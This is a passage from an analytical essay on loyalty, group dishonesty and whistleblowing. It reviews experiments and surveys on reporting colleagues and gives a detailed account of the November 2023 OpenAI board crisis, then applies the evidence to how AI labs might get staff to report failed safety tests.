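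Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) develop the second idea, arguing that a potential whistleblower often has to choose between loyalties and that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. Their argument fits the invented case of the faulty weapons test, but a leader can also invoke loyalty to a larger group as a reason to stay silent.

### Matching dice

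People can also lie together without being friends. In a 2015 experiment, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had two people roll dice in private. The first rolled and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the reports matched, each person received that number of euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

Honest pairs would match one time in six, or about 17 percent of the time. The pairs reported matches about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people who made both rolls alone. The incentive to lie was large, since an honest pair could expect about €0.58 each from a paid round (one-sixth of the average roll of 3.5), while a pair who both reported a six would get €6 each.

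The partners could both lie without agreeing to, because the first could report a six and the second could then claim to have rolled one too. Two teams at a lab could do much the same. If the second team saw a reassuring safety result from the first before running its own test, it might respond to a bad result by rerunning the test until the results matched, without anyone suggesting a cover-up. An overseer can make this harder by withholding the first team's result until the second has submitted its own. Weisel and Shalvi also found that brazen lying was less common when the partners' payments no longer depended on the same outcome, which is a reason not to give safety testers a bonus for an on-time launch.

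The high rate of matching came from a shared payment, so it is weak evidence about loyalty. But it suggests that shared self-interest may explain some of the silence that investigators attribute to loyalty, because people who would all lose from the truth have a reason to hide it even if they dislike each other.

Margarita Leib and colleagues combined 123 samples of such experiments in 2021, covering almost 11,000 people. Groups lied more when more money was at stake and less when the lie harmed a third party. When people played repeatedly, those with dishonest partners lied more, and lying increased over the rounds. These results are averages across different tasks, mostly among people who had only just met. Still, they suggest that an overseer should look for small false reports early, before a team gets used to making them.

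### A pledge that reduced cheating

Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) found in *Blind loyalty?* that loyalty can also make people more honest. In their first experiment, 57 students sat in groups of three. Some groups discussed loyalty for ten minutes, and then each member signed a pledge of loyalty to the group. The others discussed globalization and signed nothing. Each student then worked alone for five minutes, looking for pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Each pair a student claimed earned 25 cents for every member of the group. The students put their answer sheets in a recycling bin and reported their own scores, but hidden numbering let the researchers check the reported scores against the sheets afterwards.

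Of the students who had pledged loyalty, 20 percent overstated their scores, compared with 44 percent of the others. In a second experiment with 63 students, the figures were 15 and 43 percent. Fraternity and study-group members who felt more loyal to their groups also cheated less. But when competition was strong, the more loyal people cheated more.

Hildreth and colleagues attribute this to how clear the group's interests are. When those interests are unclear, a reminder of loyalty brings to mind related virtues such as honesty, but when they are clear and conflict with honesty, loyalty means serving the group. This explanation fits the competition studies better than the first two experiments, in which every false claim plainly earned money for the group. Frontier labs compete hard, so the competition results are probably the better guide to how their staff would behave.

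The evidence for the first result is thin. Six of 30 students cheated in one condition and 12 of 27 in the other, and if one fewer student had cheated in the second condition, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The students had also just talked in groups of three, so their choices may not have been independent, and there were only 19 groups. The first two experiments also can't separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of signing a moral promise, so a pledge to be honest might have worked just as well.

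There is another reason to be careful with this paper. Harvard placed its second author, Francesca Gino, on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation, and asked journals to retract four of her other articles because of concerns about data tampering, according to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing and sued the university, but a federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims in November 2026, according to Chavez (2026) in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. She has since asked him to reconsider one, for breach of contract, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

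*Blind loyalty?* is not one of the four articles. Hildreth, the first author, probably collected much of its data, since the paper describes participants at a West Coast university and sample sizes that depended on the grant money and class credits available to him. Loyalty was also the subject of his Berkeley dissertation, *The Moral Psychology of Loyalty* (2016). By contrast, the researchers who publicized the evidence of fraud wrote in *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (2023) that, as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data for the studies in question.

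This evidence is circumstantial, and a co-author's good faith does not verify the data. Carapezza (2025) reported in *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake-up call* that Max Bazerman, the third author, was shocked when Gino, a friend, was accused of falsifying results in another study they had written together. Bazerman and five other co-authors set up a website, Many Co-Authors, and asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where their data came from, but the site publishes the answers without vetting them.

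Original records would be better evidence. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (2024), Joe Simmons compared the published data from one of the disputed studies with an earlier file from Gino's survey account and identified which values had changed. For the first two experiments in *Blind loyalty?*, the equivalent records would be the students' numbered answer sheets. Until someone independent checks those sheets or repeats the experiments with many more groups, a lab should not rely on loyalty pledges to keep its staff honest.

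### When a leader asks for loyalty

In *When loyalty binds*, Hildreth (2024) reports six studies of online workers, students and fraternity members. Leaders who asked followers to do something dishonest generally got more compliance when they appealed to loyalty to the group than when they appealed to loyalty to the leader. Followers also felt better about deceiving people for the group, because they could justify it more easily.

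If this carries over to labs, an executive who wants to keep a bad result from the board would be more likely to succeed by asking staff to protect the team than by asking for a personal favor. An investigator who looked only for signs of devotion to the executive could miss this appeal to team loyalty. But online workers have little reason to be devoted to a leader they have just met, and someone who joined a lab because of its chief scientist might respond more strongly to a personal request.

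A related study, *When Your Friend is My Friend* (Berry and Hildreth, 2024), examined whether loyalty to one person extends to that person's friends. In one of its tests, described in *Can Loyalty Blind Us To Unethical Behavior?*, a fraternity member working with the researchers asked others to sign a petition supporting a friend supposedly accused of stealing campus funds. Each person would be only the second to sign, so they could not be following a crowd. Their loyalty to the fraternity member still influenced their support for the friend, whom they did not know.

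In Granovetter's terms, an organizer can lower loyal friends' thresholds before anyone can see how many others have joined. The fraternity members already knew each other, which makes the test more realistic than most, but they risked far less by signing than they would have by openly threatening to resign. Hildreth also worked on *Blind loyalty?*, so these newer studies are not an independent check on the ones in that paper.

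### Larger stakes and longer friendships

Experiments that group strangers for a few minutes may understate the effects of years of working together. Among studies that measured cohesion in the same way, Mullen and Copper found that its correlation with performance was 0.27 in existing groups and 0.16 in groups formed for a study. But existing groups have had time to grow closer through success, so longer friendships may not explain the whole difference.

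It is even harder to extrapolate from the small payments in these experiments. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares and expects that reporting a problem would delay a launch and cut their value by 5 percent. She would expect to lose $100,000, more than ten thousand times the top payment in the dice game. Leib and colleagues found that groups lie more when the stakes are higher, which suggests that the larger sum would increase the temptation to stay silent. But groups lied less when their lies hurt someone else, and a dangerous model would harm other people. No experiment shows which effect would be stronger at a lab.

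The experiments also leave out most of the later consequences of cheating or reporting it. A student who cheats for a group of strangers will probably never work with them again, and an online worker who reports a stranger loses no friends and risks no job. An engineer at an AI lab may sit next to the same colleague for years, and the company may discover a lie in its logs. The experimental results are therefore poor estimates of how many engineers would conceal a bad test result. They are more useful for finding conditions that change people's behavior, such as shared payments or seeing a partner's answer first.

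A lab could study some of those conditions with its own staff. For a year, it could randomly choose which second testers see the first team's result before starting, then have an outside evaluator repeat a sample of the tests. If the testers who saw the first result missed more of the problems the evaluator found than the other testers did, the lab would know its second tests were not independent, and could fix this without asking anyone to report a friend.

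## Surveys of willingness to report a colleague

Unlike most experiments, surveys can reach soldiers, police officers and engineers who have worked beside the same people for years. Most of the surveys below ask people whether they would report a colleague, and a few ask whether they have. Answers are much easier to collect than evidence of real reports, but people may describe what they think they should do.

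### Why close-knit groups give similar answers

Seashore's 1954 factory survey was about output, not reporting, but it helps in interpreting later surveys. He measured cohesion by asking workers whether they felt they were really part of their group and how they would feel about moving to another group for the same work and pay. He also asked them to compare their group with others on how well people got along, stuck together and helped one another.

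Output varied less among members of close-knit groups than among members of loose groups. Group norms are the likely reason, since a worker who values his teammates' opinion won't want to make them look slow or leave them to do his share. Trust in management probably affected the level of output each group settled on, because workers who suspected that faster work would bring lower pay rates or layoffs could protect one another by limiting their output.

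Seashore's cohesion questions did not cover what the group approved of, so a lab that used them would also need to ask what teammates would think of someone who reported a failed safety test to the safety committee.

A survey is also less precise if teammates think alike, because the twentieth answer from a team adds little to the first nineteen. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per team and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people on the same team. With 21 respondents per team and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3, so a survey of 420 people in 20 teams is about as precise as a survey of 140 people whose answers are independent.

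### Soldiers and Marines in Iraq

In 2006 the US military added ethics questions to its regular mental health survey of troops in Iraq. Researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. In the Army's published results, 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

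The Army's figure of 55 percent for soldiers is uncertain, because *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 581 of 1,320 soldiers, or 44 percent, for the same question. The two figures would agree if about a fifth of the soldiers had left the question blank and only the Army's calculation had excluded them, since 581 is 55 percent of about 1,056. On either figure, a large share of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. Not all of them would have refused, however, because the five-point scale included a neutral answer.

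Soldiers' answers also varied surprisingly little with the offense. By the count Warner and colleagues use, 44 percent said they would report a killing, 37 percent a failure to follow general orders, and 31 percent the needless destruction of property. Many soldiers may have been deciding whether they would inform on a comrade at all, rather than weighing each offense. Some may simply have ticked the same box for every offense.

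Comparing soldiers with Marines can't show whether the Marines' famously strong bonds explain the gap between them, because the two groups also differed in training, missions and length of tour. Soldiers' tours were about twice as long.

### Ethics training led by the unit's own leaders

The next year's survey found soldiers no more willing to report, so the general commanding a US-led division in central Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, down to the squads. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used a script and short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start a discussion. Leaders also told soldiers that investigations can confirm that a unit acted properly as well as assign blame.

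In *Engaged Leadership* (2011), Warner, the lead evaluator, explains why the division had the soldiers' supervisor teach the session instead of a chaplain or a lawyer. The supervisor knew the soldiers best, and Warner hoped that they would come to hold each other to the standard even when the supervisor was absent. The division used the soldiers' bonds with their leaders to change what the soldiers expected of each other.

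To evaluate the training, Warner and colleagues compared two anonymous surveys of one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first, from August 2007, included 397 soldiers. For the second, three to four months after the training, they randomly chose 25 soldiers from each of 20 companies, and 421 of the 500 agreed to take part.

| Soldiers who said they | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
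| Would report mistreatment of a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would report failure to follow general orders | 39.3% | 60.8% |
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Willingness to report mistreatment rose from 143 of 397 soldiers before the training to 248 of 421 after it, an increase of 22.9 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because even with a design effect of 3, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. Refusals don't explain it either. If all 79 soldiers who declined the second survey had said no, 49.6 percent would still have been willing. The fall in hitting and kicking is less certain, because it is based on only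 24 soldiers before the training and 14 after it.

It is harder to know whether the training caused the change, because the whole division received it and there was no untrained brigade for comparison. If willingness in such a brigade had risen from 36 to 45 percent over the same months, the training would account for about 14 of the 23 points. Violence in Iraq was also falling at the time, and the study found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreating civilians, so a quieter deployment could explain some of the improvement in conduct.

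Warner and colleagues partly answer this by pointing to the 2007 survey, in which soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were less willing to report a teammate. This suggests that time alone would have reduced willingness to report, which makes the increase more impressive. But the survey compared different soldiers at one moment rather than following the same soldiers over time. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not match anyone's answers before and after the training.

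Both measures were also self-reported. After the training, 97 percent of soldiers said they had received training that made clear how to behave towards non-combatants, so nearly all of them knew the approved answers. Soldiers who wanted to give those answers would have claimed more willingness to report and admitted to less misconduct, so the two improvements are weaker evidence for each other than they seem. Soldiers sealed their answers in envelopes and put them in a locked box, which should have reduced their fear of punishment but not their wish to think well of themselves.

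The researchers also did not count actual reports. Twelve soldiers in the second survey had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant, but the results do not include how many of them told anyone in authority.

The results still make a reasonable case for having team leads, rather than a compliance department, explain what staff should report. But this approach depends on the leads being ethical themselves. In the Australian military, it would have meant that the patrol commanders who had new soldiers shoot prisoners also taught them ethics. As a safeguard, a lab could have someone from outside the team attend some sessions.

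### Police officers and federal employees

In 2000, David Weisburd, Rosann Greenspan and colleagues published a national telephone survey of 925 American police officers from 121 departments. About 83 percent rejected the idea that a code of silence is an essential part of the trust that good policing requires. Yet 52 percent agreed that it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to colleagues' improper conduct, and 61 percent did not believe that officers always report even serious criminal abuses of authority. About 67 percent thought that an officer who reported a colleague was likely to get the cold shoulder.

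These answers are compatible, because an officer can dislike the code of silence and still expect other officers to enforce it. If most officers privately dislike it but nobody says so, each may overestimate how many colleagues would shun him for reporting. In that case, a police chief or the head of a lab could make reporting easier just by publishing the survey results.

Officers asked about their colleagues don't have to confess to anything themselves, but one notorious case can influence the answers of a whole department. Because the statement included the word "always", an officer who knew of a single unreported crime would have to disagree with it. The 61 percent is therefore an estimate of how many officers doubt that reporting is universal, not of how many crimes go unreported.

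In 2019, James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz came closer to measuring actual behavior by using a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees to examine whether people had reported wrongdoing. They found that moral concerns, including the conflict between fairness and loyalty, helped predict who had, even after accounting for features of the workplace and the situation.

The finding supports the experiments in which writing about fairness made people more willing to report a friend, though Young and Waytz worked on both. Only employees who had seen wrongdoing could say whether they reported it, so this part of the evidence comes from a fraction of the 42,000. People may also adjust their principles to fit what they did, stressing fairness after reporting a colleague or loyalty after keeping quiet.

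### What AI lab staff say about reporting

Evidence about AI companies is much thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), a nonprofit that supports staff who want to raise concerns, has surveyed AI employees anonymously. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. It gives quotations rather than percentages. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

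AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable asking about it. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken the company's training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could reveal that she had a concern just by learning how to raise it, which a lab can avoid by training everyone.

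People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization have probably thought more about reporting than their colleagues have, and some may have had bad experiences. AIWI is also campaigning for labs to publish their reporting policies, and its co-leader Karl Koch helped write the paper by Wilson and colleagues, which argues for a new law. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* does acknowledge that some internal systems may work relatively well, and describes an "okay" impression of at least one company's.

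AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The main questions take about five minutes and cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report on the results.

The survey has to establish that respondents work at these labs without learning who they are. AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of where a person works, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. Stricter checks would keep out more impostors but might deter the employees with the most to lose. Respondents can also decline to name their employer, and AIWI does not compare companies, which protects respondents but makes the results less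 useful to any one company's board. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* found wide differences among seven labs in the scope of their channels, their protection against retaliation and the independence of their reviews, so an average across labs may not describe any of them well.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers who responded, 82 percent had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

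The 82 percent includes anyone who kept quiet about even one concern, such as an engineer who raised nineteen others, so the remaining 18 percent are not the only AI workers who speak up. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the figure would include someone who said nothing about a product demonstration they thought was misleading. The "AI workers" surveyed may not be staff at frontier labs.

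Recruitment could also affect the figure. If people who had kept quiet were twice as likely to answer the survey as those who had not, a true rate of about 69 percent would appear as 82 percent. If they were four times as likely, the true rate would be about 53 percent. Staying silent at least once would still be common, but a board should not treat 82 percent as a measurement of its own staff.

Both reasons that Mousicos reports concern the workers' own careers and money, not loyalty to colleagues. The fear of retaliation has some basis. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the dangers that worry lab staff are not illegal. But respondents may find it easier to admit to fear than to protecting a friend. Researchers could separate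 fear from loyalty by asking engineers what they would do if reporting were completely anonymous. Those who would still stay silent must have some reason other than fear for themselves.

Companies describe their systems more favorably. Their answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) list channels such as legal and human resources departments, independent third parties and outside authorities. Both accounts can be accurate, because a channel can exist without staff knowing about it or trusting it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a new 13-page policy that treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, so answers from 2025 about OpenAI may already be out of date.

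News can also affect the answers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. A lab that surveyed its staff in September and again in November might find more fear of retaliation even if it had improved its own reporting channels in between. The Iraq study has the same weakness, which a lab could reduce by introducing changes in some teams before others and comparing the teams.

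### From stated willingness to actual reports

Both the surveys and the experiments suggest that a modest intervention can change what people say they would do. If willingness follows a bell curve, the increase after the Iraq training was about 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for reporting across all relationships in the first essay experiment. The soldiers' increase was still present after three months, while the essay writers were asked immediately after writing. Neither result shows how many more reports an overseer would receive.

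One experiment suggests that people can be far less likely to report misconduct than they predict. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange described a study in which an experimenter asked 149 students to persuade friends to join research that had plainly distressed earlier participants. The students could report him anonymously to an ethics committee. About 77 percent did as he asked and about 9 percent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, about 65 percent predicted that they would report him and only 4 percent that they would comply. These students faced an unfamiliar authority, not a colleague, so the figures can't be used to calculate how many willing soldiers or engineers would actually report. Still, they are a strong reason not to assume that 58.9 percent would report because 58.9 percent said they were willing to.

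Part of the gap arises because survey respondents are given a clear description of the offense, while an engineer has to spot a problem, recognize that it is reportable, know where to report it and then decide to act. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80, 70, 60 and 60 percent, each given that the previous ones have happened. The chance of a report is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 20 percent, even though 60 percent of those who reach the last step are willing. Raising knowledge of the channel from 60 to 90 percent would increase the chance of a report to about 30 percent. Raising willingness by the same amount would have the same effect, but telling people where to report is probably easier than making them more willing to do it.

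People may also choose a different channel from the one they favor in a survey. One respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Yet in all six cases of named AI whistleblowers that AIWI examined, the person tried internal channels first. These cases are known because the whistleblowers later went outside their organizations, so they can't be used to estimate how often an internal report settles a problem or how often staff say nothing.

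A lab can measure how often staff report problems more directly than a survey can by comparing the reports it receives with its own records. An auditor could take 50 failed safety tests from the logs and check how many were reported to the safety committee within the one-day deadline. If 30 were, staff reported 60 percent of those failures on time. Breaking the result down by team would show whether most teams have similar rates or whether some report nearly all of their failures and others almost none.

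## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Employees risk very little by saying in a survey that they would defy their superiors. In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI did defy the board, signing a letter that threatened to resign unless it brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The directors agreed to reinstate him the next night. Several people from both sides have since testified under oath, so their actions can now be compared with the reasons they gave.

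### The board's power and its reasons

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company that built and sold its models. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) explains that the directors' job was to serve the nonprofit's mission rather than shareholders. Investors had no board seats, although Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion. The directors could dismiss Altman without asking investors, and they gave investors no warning when they did.

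Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*.

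Those departures made the dismissal possible. In October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

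Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other employees involved. One allegation was about whether a new model had gone through a safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but had only heard about it secondhand.

The directors publicly accused Altman only of not being "consistently candid" with them. At the trial in 2026, Toner said that "a pattern of behavior", including resistance to the board's oversight, had led to the dismissal, rather than any single act (Fortune, 2026). She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, adds that Altman had allegedly misled the board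 about safety processes and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). The two are hard to separate at a lab, because directors cannot know whether the models are safe if they cannot believe the chief executive. Still, the board was not trying to stop a particular dangerous model, and this probably made the dismissal harder to defend to the people who built the models.

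### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman around noon on Friday, on a video call without Brockman, the board's chair. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit OpenAI that afternoon. Two leading researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also quit, according to SemiAnalysis. Sutskever had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way".

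Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported this much more than he did. Toner publicly disputed his recollection, according to Marketing AI Institute. The talks soon ended. The board approached at least four people about becoming chief executive, according to The Information. On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman, many by posting hearts.

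Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. By Toner's account, Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. About two hours later, according to the timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. Microsoft also promised to hire any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

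Employees circulated their letter overnight, and it was public by Monday morning. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces the text. The signatories complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They also objected to the board's remark that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever says Toner made this remark in response to executives' warnings that OpenAI would not survive without Altman.

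The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed after posting that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The three independent directors held out through Monday and were ready to test whether staff would really leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Platformer notes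 that his side originally wanted every director to go, so the board won something by holding out.

### How many people signed

The best figure for the staff letter is 747 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 percent. It comes from a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, which cites people with direct knowledge and gives the count as of the end of Monday. Most other figures are counts from earlier that day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* gives the initial number, and Silicon Republic counted the names on the published copy.

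| Time | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | About 500 | Engadget |
| On the published copy | 599 | Silicon Republic |
| Monday, 5:10 pm Eastern time | 738 | *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* |
| End of Monday | 747 | The Irish Times |
| Within days | More than 750 | Field |

Field's higher number may include people who signed after Monday. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). A few false or duplicate names would hardly change the total, and the directors would still have faced the likely loss of almost everyone who could run the company.

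### Microsoft's offer and the running count

Before Sunday night, an employee who threatened to resign risked losing her job and her shares if few others followed. Microsoft's promise of jobs covered everyone, so she could expect to work with Altman however many colleagues joined her. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the share of others who must act before she does, and an offer like this lowers many thresholds at once.

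A small reduction can be enough. Suppose the thresholds of 770 employees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows how many employees would eventually sign at three invented average thresholds.

| Average threshold | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 5 |
| 36% | About 64 |
| 35% | Nearly all 770 |

If an offer lowered everyone's threshold by 14 points, from an average of 50 to 36, the letter would fail. If it lowered them by 15, almost the whole company would sign. Nobody knows the real thresholds, so the table can't be used to estimate the effect of Microsoft's offer, but it does show how the offer could have been decisive without changing anyone's opinion of Altman.

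Toner's testimony supports this reading. She said that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave together and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider. Nadella testified that Microsoft completed the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours and put the possible cost of hiring Altman and his colleagues at nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Nadella made these preparations to reassure Microsoft's customers and keep Altman and Brockman from founding or joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News.

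The running count then helped the letter spread. Around 500 people, or 65 percent of the staff, had signed by the time outsiders first reported on it. The 247 or so who signed later, about a third of the total, could have known that most of their colleagues had already joined, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would have done alone.

The letter also carried weight because its first signatory was Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company. An engineer could reasonably infer that she had heard the board's case and rejected it, but would not have known that she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team this, and that she had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realizing that "she was the wind". If Murati had defended the dismissal, or even declined to sign, many people who would sign only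 after enough others had done so might have waited.

### Why they signed

The best evidence of personal loyalty to Altman is the first resignations, by Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor, which came before Microsoft had promised anybody a job. But Brockman had just lost his own board seat, and the two researchers may have left out of loyalty to him as much as to Altman. The heart emojis that employees posted on Saturday also came before Microsoft's offer, though posting one required little sacrifice.

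Some of the best-known signatories signed for reasons other than trust in Altman. Murati had given him written complaints about his management in 2022, and she later testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Sutskever had wanted the board to dismiss Altman, but told the court he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also testified that she signed to hold the company together. She feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

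Campbell's reason was closer to loyalty to the mission than to a leader, and probably overlapped with solidarity among colleagues. Hundreds of employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which does not mention Altman. Someone who wanted above all to keep working with the same team had a strong reason to sign the letter, because the team was about to leave. But the slogan was also useful for bargaining, so it is poor evidence of how attached those employees were to each other.

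Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy staff shares at an $86 billion valuation. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Typical equity packages were worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, another summary of that reporting, cites one employee as saying that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake.

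The directors gave in before employees had to act on their threat to leave for Microsoft, which would have helped show whether they signed the letter out of loyalty or to protect their shares. Loyal employees would have followed Altman, while those protecting their shares would have hoped never to act on the threat, especially as some doubted Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". This fits the financial explanation better, but it comes from one anonymous person after the event.

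A similar dispute would now put far more money at risk. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had not worried about losing his equity, but by May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged at the same trial that his shares were worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026).

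The board's failure to explain itself angered people, and the signatories complained about it directly. The directors had a 52-page memo but showed staff none of it. They had hurried to act before Altman could stop them and, according to Platformer, had not planned for what would follow. Releasing the memo would also have exposed Murati as its main source.

A fuller explanation might have slowed the signing of the letter, but it would not have persuaded everyone. Murati and Sutskever knew the board's reasons better than almost anyone and signed anyway. A week after Altman's return, a senior employee told Semafor that staff were happy to have him back but "still in the dark about a lot of things". At least some people, then, wanted Altman back whether or not they learned why the board had dismissed him. Others were less content and had started looking for jobs at competitors.

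Some employees felt pressure to sign. Business Insider's sources said that many did, but the summaries give no number, and people who regret signing have a reason to blame pressure. The claim is plausible because only 23 people had not signed, so a returning chief executive could easily have learned who they were. They would not have stood out if half the staff had not signed.

Altman also knew about the letter before the directors received it. Field reports that in text messages lawyers produced at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. He has said that he was going to accept his dismissal until others resisted it. The commentator Zvi writes in *OpenAI #16* that a 2026 New Yorker investigation gives a different account. The messages partly support both accounts, since Altman also offered to "just walk away" if that would help. They do not show that he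 pressed anyone to sign.

The available evidence is not enough to separate some of these motives. Employees who were loyal to Altman and employees who wanted to sell their shares both had reason to demand his return. Solidarity and pressure are also hard to tell apart, because wanting colleagues' approval and fearing their disapproval can feel much the same. Researchers could learn more by matching the time of each signature with the signer's team and shareholdings. If recent hires with little equity signed as quickly as employees about to sell millions of dollars in shares, money would look less important. An anonymous vote that Monday would have been the best test of pressure, but nobody held one.

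### Was the board right?

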